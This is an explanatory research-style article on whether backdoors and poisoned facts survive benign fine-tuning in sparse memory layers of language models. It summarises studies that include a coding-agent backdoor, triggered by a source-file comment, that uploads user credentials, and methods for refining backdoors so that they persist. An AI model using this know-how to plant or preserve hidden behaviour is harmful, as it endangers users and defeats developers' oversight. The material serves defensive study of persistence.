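# Persistence of harmful writes in low-interference memory slots

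## What are memory slots, and how is new learning written into them?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Its abilities depend on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most developers leave the parameters alone after releasing a model. A model that keeps learning after release has to change some of them, and changing them to learn new material tends to damage older abilities. One proposed remedy adds a large table of extra parameters to the model. Each entry in the table is a memory slot, and the model reads only a few slots for any single input. New knowledge is stored in slots that the model seldom reads when processing ordinary text, so changing them has little effect on its other abilities.

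The same arrangement may also protect harmful writes. A rarely read slot could hold a false or malicious response that someone planted or that the model learned from bad data. In ordinary models, later training on clean data often erodes such responses, but it may not do so if little else uses the slot. No published experiment appears to have measured this directly. *STAPLE* (2026), a paper on adding memory to already trained models, describes earlier studies of writable memory layers as emphasising the acquisition and retention of knowledge. Research on planted behaviour that outlasts later training is largely a separate literature.

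### Updates, interference and forgetting

Training uses gradient updates. The trainer feeds the model a batch of text and computes the loss, a number that is large when the model gave low probability to the tokens that came next. The gradient holds one number for each parameter, which measures how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. An optimiser then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes a parameter θ with gradient g to θ − ηg, where the learning rate η sets the step size. Fine-tuning is the same procedure on a model that has already had its main training, usually with a narrower set of texts.

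The same parameters serve many purposes, so a step taken for one purpose affects the others. If a is the gradient that some old material produces and b is the gradient that new material produces, an SGD step on the new material changes the loss on the old by roughly −η(a · b), where a · b is the sum of the two gradients' products at each parameter. When the sum is positive, the old ability improves along with the new one, and when it is negative, the old ability gets worse, which is called interference. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) sorts the parameters of language models by the sign of their own product and reports that 50% to 75% were "conflicting", meaning that their movement raised the loss on the old material. The helpful contributions of the rest were generally too small to make up for it. Isolation relies on the fact that a parameter whose gradient on the new material is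 exactly zero adds nothing to the sum.

Catastrophic forgetting is large-scale interference, in which a model loses much of its earlier ability when it trains on new data. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying trade-off as one between plasticity, the ability to keep learning, and stability, the ability to retain what was learned. Developers manage this trade-off by replaying old data, adjusting each update to avoid directions that matter to old tasks, penalising changes to important parameters, or giving new tasks their own parameters.

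Memory slots are separate parameters of this kind, and so are adapters, which are small sets of added weights that a developer trains while the main model stays frozen. The most common adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two much thinner matrices to an existing weight matrix. Some variants also keep each new adapter orthogonal (at right angles) to earlier ones. An ordinary LoRA adapter is stored separately from the old weights but is used together with them on every input. A knowledge edit instead changes the weights directly, with a computed update intended to alter one fact and leave the rest alone.

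### What makes a write harmful

A write is a training update that changes the values of particular slots or of an adapter. It is harmful if it stores a false, poisoned or misaligned response, whether an attacker planted the response or the model learned it by accident. Gradient descent works the same way in both cases as it does in useful learning, by lowering the loss on whatever text the trainer supplies.

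The best-studied harmful behaviour is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), a small model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer like Quito. An attacker adds the phrase "Quartz ledger:" to the start of some training examples and changes their targets to agree with whatever the user suggested. After training, a user who suggests Quito still gets the answer Lima, unless the prompt begins with the phrase. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the planted response, and it is near 1.00 for a working backdoor in Khilar's models. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts that the model answers correctly. With a stealthy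 backdoor it stays at about 0.88, so the owner doesn't notice the change.

The owner may well go on to train such a model on clean data without knowing of the harmful write, which is called benign fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in models that write and run code, so that a comment in a source file made the model issue a command that uploads the user's credentials to an attacker. At release, the attack worked on every test input that contained the trigger. After 3,000 benign updates, it worked on 20% of them in a 7-billion-parameter model and 7% in a 30-billion-parameter one.

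A behaviour's persistence is how much of it remains after later training. Zhan and colleagues report the success rate after that training. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, divide that rate by the success rate before it, which gives the two backdoors just described persistences of 20% and 7%. A high ratio doesn't mean a backdoor is reliable, since one that worked on half of the triggered prompts at the start and still works on half has a persistence of 100%.

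Benign fine-tuning erases a backdoor through interference, the same process that erases useful knowledge. The sum a · b from above applies again, with the loss on the harmful behaviour in place of the loss on old material. Gradient compatibility is how much an update computed from clean data also raises or lowers the loss on the harmful behaviour. Some forgetting therefore helps defenders, and a technique that removes interference may also remove an unintended safeguard.

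### Inside a memory layer

The architecture goes back to *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019). Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, working at Meta, enlarged it to as many as 128 billion memory parameters and found the greatest benefit on factual questions. In a standard transformer, the network design behind current language models, each block has an attention layer, which mixes information across tokens, followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and uses all of its weights every time. A memory layer takes the place of the feed-forward network in one or a few blocks. (Some later versions keep the feed-forward network and add the memory beside it.)

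Each slot i holds a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, both lists of trainable numbers. The key decides when the layer reads the slot, and the value is the content it then returns. For each token the layer starts from x, the token's current internal representation, and multiplies it by a learned matrix to get a query q. It compares the query with the keys by taking the products kᵢ · q, and keeps only the k slots with the largest products. A softmax turns those k products into positive scores that add up to one:

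sᵢ = exp(kᵢ · q) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ · q), with the sum running over the k chosen slots.

The layer then returns the weighted sum of the values, y = Σᵢ sᵢvᵢ. Suppose k is 3 and the products are 2, 1 and 0. The scores come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so two-thirds of what the layer returns is the content of the best-matching slot. Last comes gating, which lets the input decide how much of each component passes through:

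output = (y ⊙ silu(xᵀW₁))ᵀW₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices that all slots share, ⊙ is elementwise multiplication, and silu(z) is z times the sigmoid of z. Silu(z) is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 22 layers and replaced the feed-forward network in layer 12 with a memory of one million slots. Each value has 1,024 numbers. The layer has four heads, meaning four lookups side by side with different key projections, and each head reads k = 32 slots. That makes 32 × 4 = 128 reads per token, or about 0.013% of the table. (Lin and colleagues give the product as 1,024 at one point, which is a slip.)

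Comparing every query with a million keys would be slow, so the layer uses product keys. It stores two lists of half-length keys, and each slot's full key pairs one entry from the first list with one from the second. Two lists of 1,024 half-keys therefore give just over a million full keys. The layer splits the query in two, finds the best k matches for each half in the corresponding list, and looks for the best pairings only among those. Each lookup takes 2,048 short comparisons instead of a million long ones.

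Because y = Σᵢ sᵢvᵢ, the gradient for a value vᵢ is the gradient for y multiplied by the score sᵢ. In the example with three slots, the best match receives two-thirds of the correction and the weakest receives 9%. A slot outside the chosen k receives no gradient, so a step of plain SGD leaves its value exactly unchanged. A low-interference slot is one that ordinary inputs rarely read, so its value rarely changes, and changing it rarely affects anything else.

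### How sparse memory finetuning picks its slots

The architecture alone does not isolate new learning. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuning the memory model, or training every slot that a batch read, caused more forgetting than training a restricted set of slots. Some slots serve general purposes such as syntax, and the model reads them for nearly every text. Sparse memory finetuning therefore updates only the slots that the model uses much more for a new text than for ordinary text.

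To find them, the method borrows TF-IDF, a score that search engines use to find words typical of one document. Before any new learning starts, the developers run 1,000 random batches of ordinary web text through the model and record which slots each batch reads. Then, for each batch of new material, every slot i gets the score

score(i) = c(i) / C × ln[(B + 1) / (b(i) + 1)]

where c(i) is the number of times the batch reads slot i, C is the number of reads of all slots together, B is the number of background batches (1,000), and b(i) is how many of those read slot i at least once. The first factor rewards heavy use now, and the logarithm rewards rarity in ordinary text.

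For example, in a batch of 10,000 reads, a slot that accounts for 40 reads and appears in none of the 1,000 background batches scores 0.004 × ln(1,001), or about 0.028. A slot that accounts for 200 reads but appears in 900 of the background batches scores 0.02 × ln(1,001/901), or about 0.002. The first slot's score is about thirteen times as high, although the batch read it a fifth as often. A slot that appears in all 1,000 background batches scores zero, however often the new text reads it.

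The method then keeps the t slots with the highest scores and masks the gradients of the others, so training changes only the values of the top t slots. All the slots that a token reads still contribute to the output. The keys and the rest of the model stay frozen.

Nobody has tested what this method would do to a harmful write, but the formula allows some inferences. The method would place a false statement exactly as it places a true one, in slots that the model seldom reads when processing ordinary text. Suppose the slot scoring 0.028 now holds something false, and the developers keep teaching the model clean material by the same method. If the model read that slot twice in 10,000 reads on a clean batch, the slot would score about 0.0014, even lower than the common slot. The mask would then probably leave it unchanged, so occasional reading would not be enough to repair it.

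A clean batch that read the slot 40 times, though, would rank it near the top and rewrite it. The background counts come from the original web text and do not change as learning goes on, so a slot that took on new content yesterday still has the same score as an empty one. The rule therefore protects what the model learned in its main training and gives no special protection to anything written since, good or bad. A related design, the gated memory table, shows that this can matter. It is a built-in table addressed by short token sequences, and its output passes through a learned gate and other shared weights, called the fusion parameters, on its way into the model. *Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026) found that online gradient writes to such a table kept only 2 to 4 of 16 facts after a second write, although rows that no write addresses keep their exact values.

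### Results with a million slots

Lin and colleagues tested sparse memory finetuning on two streams of new knowledge. The first was 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, rephrased as statements. The model received one fact at a time, in a batch filled with 64 paraphrases of it, and updated t = 500 slots per step. Throughout, they checked the model on material outside the stream, including NaturalQuestions, a benchmark of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. Full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, cut the model's F1 score on NaturalQuestions (a measure of overlap between the given and the correct answer) by 89%, LoRA cut it by 71%, and sparse memory finetuning cut it by 11%, with the same amount of new learning. The second stream was 1,824 passages from Wikipedia articles, with t = 10,000 because each passage holds more information. Sparse memory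 finetuning matched the alternatives on the target questions with much less forgetting.

These results measure how well old knowledge survives new writes. The trivia stream provides only limited evidence of how well a write survives later training. Sparse memory finetuning reached an F1 above 0.7 across all 1,000 target facts, so a good share of the writes must have survived later ones. But those later writes followed the same selective rule. The experiment did not test benign fine-tuning of the whole model, which is much more disruptive.

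When Lin and colleagues computed the rarity factor from the trivia questions instead of web text, the model learned about as much but forgot more, because the score no longer steered updates away from slots the model uses for general text. When they dropped the rarity factor and ranked slots by raw read counts, the model still learned about as well at t = 500 but forgot more, and at t = 50 the gap widened on both learning and forgetting.

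Lin and colleagues define a fact's core set as the slots that the model reads on every paraphrase of the fact and also when answering the question about it. A core set typically has 100 to 500 slots, but updating far fewer was often enough for a correct answer. Updating 25 of 477 slots was enough for a question about how long the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin was banned, and 25 of 169 was enough for the name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp*. A question about the first American-born winner of golf's British Open needed 100 of 193. The method chose which slots to train without access to the question, but its choices mostly matched the core set and often clustered at the ends of names.

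A single false fact could therefore sit in a few dozen slots out of a million. It would surface only if the model reads those slots when asked the relevant question. A good low-interference slot is rarely read in general but regularly read on the right prompt. A trigger has the same profile, although the experiments planted none.

### The optimiser matters too

Lin and colleagues first trained their memory model with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, and it already forgot less than the other methods did. Switching to SGD reduced its forgetting further but did not do the same for the other methods. Full fine-tuning with SGD reached an F1 of 0.65 on the new trivia facts only at a learning rate that lowered its NaturalQuestions score to 0.01, from 0.14 at the gentlest settings. They attribute SGD's effect on the memory model to an interaction between sparse updates and three features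 of AdamW: adaptive per-parameter step sizes, momentum and weight decay. They did not isolate how each feature contributes.

Momentum and weight decay may be one reason. AdamW keeps a running average of past gradients, so it continues to move a parameter for some steps after its gradient has dropped to zero. Weight decay also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, even if the current batch didn't use it. With a constant learning rate of 0.0005 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a slot that no input ever read would lose about 39% of its size over 10,000 steps, unless the software skips rows without a gradient. An unread slot is therefore guaranteed to stay unchanged under plain SGD, but not under AdamW. The choice of optimiser could decide whether a harmful write stays unchanged or slowly fades, though this is inferred from arithmetic and no one has reported measuring it.

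Evidence from an ordinary part of the network also suggests that rare use does not protect parameters. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, froze different groups of parameters while models trained on new text, and traced the forgetting to output embeddings, the vectors a model uses to score each word in its vocabulary as the next token. The damage was concentrated in the vectors of words that were rare in the new text. A one-line change to the optimiser removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in the seven stable configurations they tried, while repairing the drifted vectors afterwards recovered under 5%. Unlike an unread memory slot, which receives no gradient, the vector of an absent word receives a small one at every position because the model scores the whole vocabulary each time.

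### Smaller models with memory added afterwards

The model in the original experiments had a memory layer from the start of training, but most models have none. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to an existing half-billion-parameter model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B. They replaced the feed-forward networks in three of its layers with new memory layers, which made the model's output incoherent. They then trained only the new layers on general conversations until the model produced coherent text again, a stage they call recovery or healing. After that, they taught it new facts through sparse updates.

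They also proposed a different score for choosing slots, based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. Each slot's score is p × ln(p/r), where p is the slot's share of the current batch's reads and r is its share of background use. The score is high for slots that account for a much larger share of the batch's reads than of background use. In the TriviaQA experiment, the older TF-IDF score better preserved performance on NaturalQuestions, while on SimpleQA the KL score gave more stable learning. Full fine-tuning damaged performance on arithmetic word problems in both experiments. The evidence is thin, and the paper is inconsistent about its setup. It gives the recovery set as 20,000 examples in one place and 10,000 in another, and names two different target tasks for the last stage.

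A month later, the same four researchers published a more careful comparison, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026). They trained the same small model on 60,000 questions from a medical exam, and compared memory layers that replace the feed-forward network with layers that sit beside it and add a scaled contribution. Each of the three memory layers had 16,384 slots, and each training step updated 512 of them. They measured forgetting by perplexity on Wikipedia text (how badly the model predicts it, so lower is better) and accuracy on TriviaQA.

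| Method | Medical exam accuracy | Wikipedia perplexity | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.344 | 13.1 | 0.256 |
| Memory replaces the network, KL score | 0.354 | 16.6 | 0.179 |
| Memory added beside it, KL score | 0.369 | 12.7 | 0.252 |
| Memory added beside it, TF-IDF score | 0.346 | 12.8 | 0.255 |
| LoRA | 0.390 | 15.5 | 0.193 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.398 | 18.9 | 0.163 |

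At this size, replacing the feed-forward network with the memory caused about as much forgetting as LoRA and produced only a fraction of the learning. Adding the memory beside the network kept both measures of old knowledge nearly level, but the model learned about half as much as with the two conventional methods. The result from the model with a million slots, equal learning with less forgetting, therefore did not carry over. Gupta and colleagues describe the work as in progress. They used one model and one subject, and they did not separate the effect of sparse updates from that of the initial stage, in which they trained the whole memory.

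In one variant, training also adjusts the scale of the added contribution, a single number per layer. That number multiplies everything the layer's slots return, so later training that changed it would strengthen or weaken all of the layer's earlier writes, including those in slots the later data never read.

How often a slot is updated also depends on the size of the table. Three passes over 60,000 examples in batches of 16 make 11,250 steps. With 512 of 16,384 slots updated per step, the average slot in each layer was updated about 350 times. In the table with a million slots, 1,000 steps at t = 500 can update at most half of the slots. Slots in the small table are updated far more often, so they are hardly isolated. If isolation does protect harmful writes, the effect should grow with the size of the memory, and the largest memory used for sparse memory finetuning in these three studies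 is sixty times the size of the smallest.

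## Why does later training erase some learned behaviour and leave the rest?

Benign fine-tuning contains no examples of the harmful response, so it changes a harmful write only as a side effect of learning something else. A short calculation gives the size and direction of that side effect for a single update. It shows why an unread memory slot should be left unchanged, and why the behaviour stored there may weaken anyway.

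### One clean update

Let H be the model's loss on the harmful behaviour. H is low when the model finds the planted response very probable in the situation meant to bring it out. Let h be the gradient of H, and let g be the gradient from a batch of clean data. A step of SGD moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηg. For a small step, a smooth function changes by its gradient multiplied by the movement, so

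H(θ − ηg) ≈ H(θ) − η(h · g)

If h · g is positive, the clean batch happens to strengthen the harmful behaviour, and if it is negative, the batch weakens it. The product is a sum over all parameters, so it splits according to where they sit:

h · g = Σ hᵢ · gᵢ (slots that hold the write) + Σ hⱼ · gⱼ (shared parameters)

The shared parameters are everything else the harmful response depends on: slots that many inputs read, keys, gates, and the attention and feed-forward weights. If the clean batch doesn't read slot i, gᵢ is zero and the slot adds nothing. The shared sum is rarely zero, even when the write changed only slot values, because the response still depends on the shared weights. Suppose H is 0.10, the learning rate is 0.01, the slots contribute 0 and the shared parameters contribute −3. The new loss is 0.10 − 0.01 × (−3) = 0.13, so the harmful response has become slightly less likely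 although its slots haven't changed. Sparse memory finetuning freezes the shared weights, which removes most of the shared sum as well.

When a clean batch does read the slot, its effect on the harmful response depends on how strongly it reads the slot and on the direction of its gradient. A value's gradient scales with its slot's score, so for one triggered token with score s and one clean token with score s′, the slot's term is s × s′ × (u · u′), where u and u′ are the two tokens' gradients for the lookup result. With scores of 0.3 and 0.02, s × s′ is 0.006. If a corrective example read the slot as strongly as the trigger does, the product would be 0.09, fifteen times as much. The dot product u · u′ can have either sign and is often small, because two unrelated directions in a space of 1,024 numbers, the size of one value in the memory layer of Lin and colleagues, typically have a cosine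 of about 0.03 in magnitude. A clean update can therefore change a slot without undoing its contribution to the harmful response.

*Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) tested this kind of prediction directly on single updates, though not on harmful behaviour. It studied models that update their own weights as they process text, including text they have generated. Before each update on a generated chunk, the experimenters compared the update's gradient with the gradient of the next real passage. They then measured how much worse the model predicted that passage if it kept the update. In models of 125 million and 760 million parameters, updates tended to worsen the prediction more when the two gradients conflicted more strongly. Gradients from pairs of real passages agreed on average, with mean cosines between about 0.1 and 0.48.

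A model that always picks its top-scoring token keeps giving the planted answer until another token overtakes it, even if the loss on that answer rises. If the planted token leads its only serious rival by 5 points of raw score, its probability is about 99.3%. Clean training that cuts the lead to 4 lowers the probability to 98.2% and leaves the output unchanged. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) proves an exact version of this for models whose final scoring layer stays frozen. In these models, an answer flips only when the change in the model's internal representation, measured along the direction that separates the two tokens, exceeds the answer's initial lead. Two harmful behaviours that both work every time can therefore differ greatly in how much change it takes to make them fail.

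### How often later training reaches a slot

The slot term stays at zero only as long as no clean batch updates the slot. If each step updates the slot with probability p, independently of the other steps, the chance that it is still untouched after T steps is (1 − p)^T. With p = 0.00001 and 100,000 steps, the expected number of updates is 1 and the chance of none is 0.37. With p = 0.001 and 10,000 steps, the expected number is 10 and the chance of none is about 0.00005. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured p for a slot that holds a harmful write.

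A single write normally occupies many slots. If a write used 100 slots, each with p = 0.00001, about 37 of them would be untouched after 100,000 steps, while the chance that all 100 escaped would be negligible. Lin and colleagues found that 25 slots were enough for some facts, so a write that used more slots than it needed might survive the loss of many of them. This estimate treats the slots as independent, which is too simple. Slots that serve one topic tend to be read together, so clean data probably miss the whole group or reach most of it at once.

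The chance p that a training step updates a given slot depends heavily on how the later training works. In the document experiment of Lin and colleagues, a full batch holds 64 sequences of 512 tokens. At 128 reads per token, that is about 4.2 million reads from a table of a million slots, or about four per slot. If a developer used ordinary fine-tuning and updated every slot that a batch read, a slot of average use would change at nearly every step. A slot with p = 0.001 would have to be read thousands of times less often than average. Under sparse memory finetuning, with 10,000 slots updated per step and updates spread evenly, p would be about 0.01, and practically every slot would change during the document experiment's 1,824 steps. With 500 slots per step and 1,000 steps, as in the trivia experiment, about 61% would stay untouched.

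Updates do not spread evenly across memory slots. With a scoring rule based on KL divergence, Gupta and colleagues' model learned the medical exam material better, but one variant lost 2.2 more percentage points on TriviaQA than it did with their other rule. They suggest that the KL rule keeps choosing the most heavily read slots, so those slots change repeatedly and lose facts they held.

Repeated changes can also cancel each other out. Wu trained the built-in memory table of a large model on seven language tasks in a row and tracked how the model's internal representations of general mathematics problems moved. The squared movement from start to finish was about 15% of the sum of the squared movements in the separate rounds, because later rounds largely reversed earlier ones. An update count therefore gives an upper limit on how well a slot has been isolated, but doesn't show how far the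 slot's content has moved.

### Losing a behaviour while its slots stay unread

Weight decay is the simplest reason a slot that no clean text reads can still lose its effect. AdamW multiplies every parameter by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient, so after T steps at a constant learning rate an unread value has shrunk to (1 − ηλ)^T of its original size. This is the exposure model's formula with ηλ in place of p. The masks used in sparse memory finetuning do not prevent this by themselves. Goyal and colleagues, among others, set the gradients of unselected slots to zero, but weight decay shrinks a parameter even when its gradient is zero.

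*Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in released models' input embedding tables, which hold one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. If a token never occurs in the training text, its row gets no gradient, just like an unread memory slot. In OLMoE, a model trained on 5.13 trillion tokens, 251 rows had shrunk almost to nothing, and none of their tokens occurred in a 364-million-token sample of its training data. Of those rows, 250 had lengths between 3.2 and 3.5 trillionths, close to what the decay formula predicts. Rows for tokens that did occur had lengths between 0.11 and 0.60. In controlled runs without weight decay, rows for unseen tokens kept their normal size.

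That took a whole pretraining run. Fine-tuning is shorter, and its weight decay is usually weaker. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, 3,000 steps would shrink an unread value by about 0.15%, compared with 39% over 10,000 steps at the stronger settings in the earlier example. Weight decay could therefore remove a harmful write over a long period of continued pretraining, but would hardly shrink it over a typical fine-tuning run.

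Later training can also reduce or eliminate a slot's contribution by changing the query or the keys. In the earlier three-slot example, the products of query and key were 2, 1 and 0, and the best match supplied about 67% of the returned content. If training elsewhere in the network shifted the query so that this slot's product fell from 2 to 1, its share would drop to 42%. If the product fell far enough for other slots to push it out of the top k, its share would be zero. *Large Product Key Memory for Pretrained Language Models* (2020) describes an extreme version of this as a hypothesis called catastrophic drift. It holds that slots that go a long time without updates become stale because the rest of the model has changed, and the model stops using them. It also holds that fine-tuning should make this worse because it uses little data and few steps. The hypothesis was meant to explain why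 adding such a memory to pretrained models gave disappointing results, and it did not concern harmful content.

Wu separates these effects by splitting the change in a layer's output on an old input into two parts. One comes from applying the layer's new weights to the representation it used to receive, and the other comes from changes in the representation it receives from earlier layers. The second part can be large even if the layer itself never trains. Lin and colleagues' model has one memory layer and freezes everything else, so every parameter before the lookup stays fixed and no update can change the queries. Gupta and colleagues' model has memory in three layers, so a write in the first can shift the queries that reach the other two.

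Besides changing the lookup, later training could silence the slot without altering its value. It could push the layer's gating factor towards zero on the triggered input, or lead later layers to ignore the slot's output.

Such losses may be temporary. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on invented biographies, then on new biographies whose answers came from a limited range. Accuracy on old facts with answers outside that range collapsed, partly recovered although the old facts never reappeared, and then slowly declined. The collapse happened because each new fact moved the model's internal representations towards the new range of answers, and since all the questions had a similar form, the representations of all the old facts shifted the same way. Subtracting this common shift from the model's outputs removed the collapse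 and left only the slow decline, which came from changes specific to each fact.

Palit and colleagues found the same shift in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with a billion parameters. Removing the single largest direction from each weight update brought back most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of equal size did nothing. Training alone brought the facts back when the model learned arbitrary details about invented people, but not when it learned the manufacturers of real products, where the type of product gives a clue to the answer. They did not study harmful behaviour. If a harmful response behaved in the same way, a low attack success rate after narrow clean training would not prove that training had erased it, and further training could bring some of it back.

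### Two inferences from the slot-picking rule

The slot-picking rule of sparse memory finetuning supports two inferences about harmful writes, and nobody has tested either.

The fixed background counts give no special protection to anything the model learned after release, so a later write can overwrite an earlier one, harmless or harmful, whenever the two share slots. Wu's experiment shows that this can happen on a large scale in a memory table with a different addressing scheme. Each of the seven tasks trained between 51,018 and 149,809 rows of the table and shared only 1,277 to 4,911 of them with earlier tasks. The average loss on earlier tasks still rose by 0.305 after later ones, about as much as when Wu trained a single LoRA adapter on all seven (0.300). General ability hardly changed, and the loss on mathematics solutions fell by 0.01. Wu attributes much of the forgetting to rows for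 the chat format, which the model reads for every training example. Almost any later training in the same format could overwrite a harmful write that depended on such rows.

The background counts are also too coarse to identify the slots that later training is least likely to read. If one batch in 1,000 reads a slot, there is a 37% chance that its count will still be zero after the 1,000 background batches that Lin and colleagues used. Goyal and colleagues used at most 200, which raises the chance to at least 82%. A slot that one batch in 100,000 reads would almost certainly have a count of zero too, so the rule would often give both slots the same rarity score. If later clean batches read slots at the same rate as background batches, the chance that a slot would go unread through 10,000 of them is about 0.005% for the first slot and 90% for the second. Writes that look equally isolated when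 the model learns them could therefore last for very different lengths of time.

The other inference is that corrective text about the same subject should reach the slots of a harmful write, while general text should mostly miss them. Paraphrases of a fact share a core set of slots with the question about it, so text stating the true answer should read many of the slots that hold the false one. The rule should rank those slots high because general text seldom uses them. A backdoor would be harder to reach this way. Its content might sit in slots that the model reads only when the trigger is present, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't include it in the corrective text.

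### What Zhan and colleagues measured

The best measurements of how clean training erodes a planted behaviour come from models without memory layers. Zhan and colleagues planted their credential-stealing backdoor in coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. They split 9,094 recorded attempts at software tasks into sets for planting the backdoor, testing it and clean training, with no task in more than one set. For the clean training, they first ran 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 successful attempts, nearly five passes through the data. They then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving tasks. After each stage they tested the model on 100 inputs with the trigger and on the same 100 without it.

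The supervised stage cut the success rate from 100% to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with the 20% and 7% already reported for the 7-billion and 30-billion models. After reinforcement learning, the three rates were 7%, 20% and 8%, respectively. Each rate comes from 100 test inputs, so a one-point change is a single input. In a second test, which put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the conversation, the 30-billion model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues leave open what caused the rise and whether it would recur. No model issued the malicious command on any of the 100 clean inputs during this stage.

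Zhan and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with a learning rate of 0.0000005, a hundred times smaller than in the supervised stage, and for a twentieth as many steps. Adam-type optimisers move each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, so the parameters could move only about 1/2,000 as far during reinforcement learning. The backdoors' survival in this experiment therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning in general spares them.

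The explanation for this erosion uses two quantities derived from the first-order formula above, strength and gradient compatibility. Strength is −log(H + ε), where H is the loss on the harmful response and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite, so a lower loss means a higher strength. Gradient compatibility is (h · g)/‖h‖, the component of the clean gradient g along the harmful-loss gradient h. Clean training initially weakens the backdoor when this component is negative and reinforces it when it is positive.

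Zhan and colleagues then varied strength and compatibility separately in the 7-billion model, holding the other nearly constant. With compatibility close to zero, the weakest versions ended the supervised stage with a 23% success rate, and the strongest with up to 95%. At two fixed levels of strength, higher compatibility generally went with higher survival, though not at every point. When compatibility is near zero, the formula predicts almost no change at the first step, so the losses in the weaker versions must have come from later steps, after the gradients had changed, or from effects that a first-order formula leaves out. For these tests, they used an earlier division of the data in which some of the sets overlapped, and they describe the separation of the two quantities as approximate.

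Next they refined each backdoored model before release to raise both quantities, without access to the developer's training data. The table shows the result, with success rates from the main test.

| Model | Version | Strength at release | Compatibility at release | Success after supervised training | Success after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary backdoor | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% | 7% |
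| 3 billion | Refined | 11.5 | +0.001 | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary backdoor | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | Refined | 14.3 | +0.016 | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary backdoor | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | Refined | 16.1 | +0.024 | 37% | 36% |

Within each model, higher strength and compatibility went with higher survival. This pattern did not hold between models, since the refined 30-billion model scored higher on both quantities than the refined 7-billion one, yet its backdoor survived half as often. The success rate at release could not have revealed the difference in survival in the 7-billion model, where a backdoor that worked on every triggered input kept only a fifth of its effect after clean training. Ordinary tests of ability would not have revealed it either, because the refined 7-billion model and the version with the ordinary backdoor both solved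 27 of 300 benchmark tasks after both stages. Cui and colleagues reached the related theoretical conclusion that if the gradients of a backdoor and of the clean task are aligned, training that improves the clean task also keeps the backdoor's loss low.

Two refined versions that Zhan and colleagues built as comparisons issued the malicious command on 87% and 99% of inputs without the trigger. Clean training brought the attack to zero within the first pass through the data. The clean examples covered the situations in which these models misbehaved, so each one pushed directly against the harmful response. But both versions also had negative compatibility, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A narrow trigger protects a backdoor from this kind of correction, much as rare reading would protect a slot from clean updates.

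More training on the same data barely weakened the backdoor remaining in the 7-billion model. Another 3,100 supervised updates on the original 5,000 attempts lowered its success rate from 20% to 17%, and a further 800 lowered it to 16%. Starting from the 17% model, 3,100 updates on 4,871 fresh attempts lowered it to 2%. One likely reason is that g shrinks once the model has fitted its clean data, so the product h · g shrinks too and erosion stops, while new data produce large gradients again. But the fresh attempts were also unsuccessful ones, so we can't conclude from this comparison that novelty made the difference. The initial choice of data mattered too, since the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion model kept a 40% success rate after supervised training with the earlier, partly overlapping division of the data, instead of 20%.

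Model size may affect how much learned behaviour survives later training, but the evidence conflicts. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports that when a rare task appeared in only one of every 100 training batches, larger models kept more of it between appearances, and ordinary text interfered less with the task's gradients in those models. In the 20-million-parameter model, the similarity between the gradients of ordinary text and the direction that improved the task varied widely from batch to batch. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes backdoors planted by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text, which survived supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning at both 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. It offers a similar hypothesis about size. The experiments of Zhan and colleagues show no clear pattern. The ordinary backdoor survived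 best in the 7-billion model in the main test, but best in the 30-billion model when the trigger came at the first possible place. Planting the backdoor had already cut the largest model's score on ordinary coding tasks from 101 of 300 to 20, so that model may be a poor guide to the effect of size.

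## Do planted behaviours last longer in parameters that training seldom changes?

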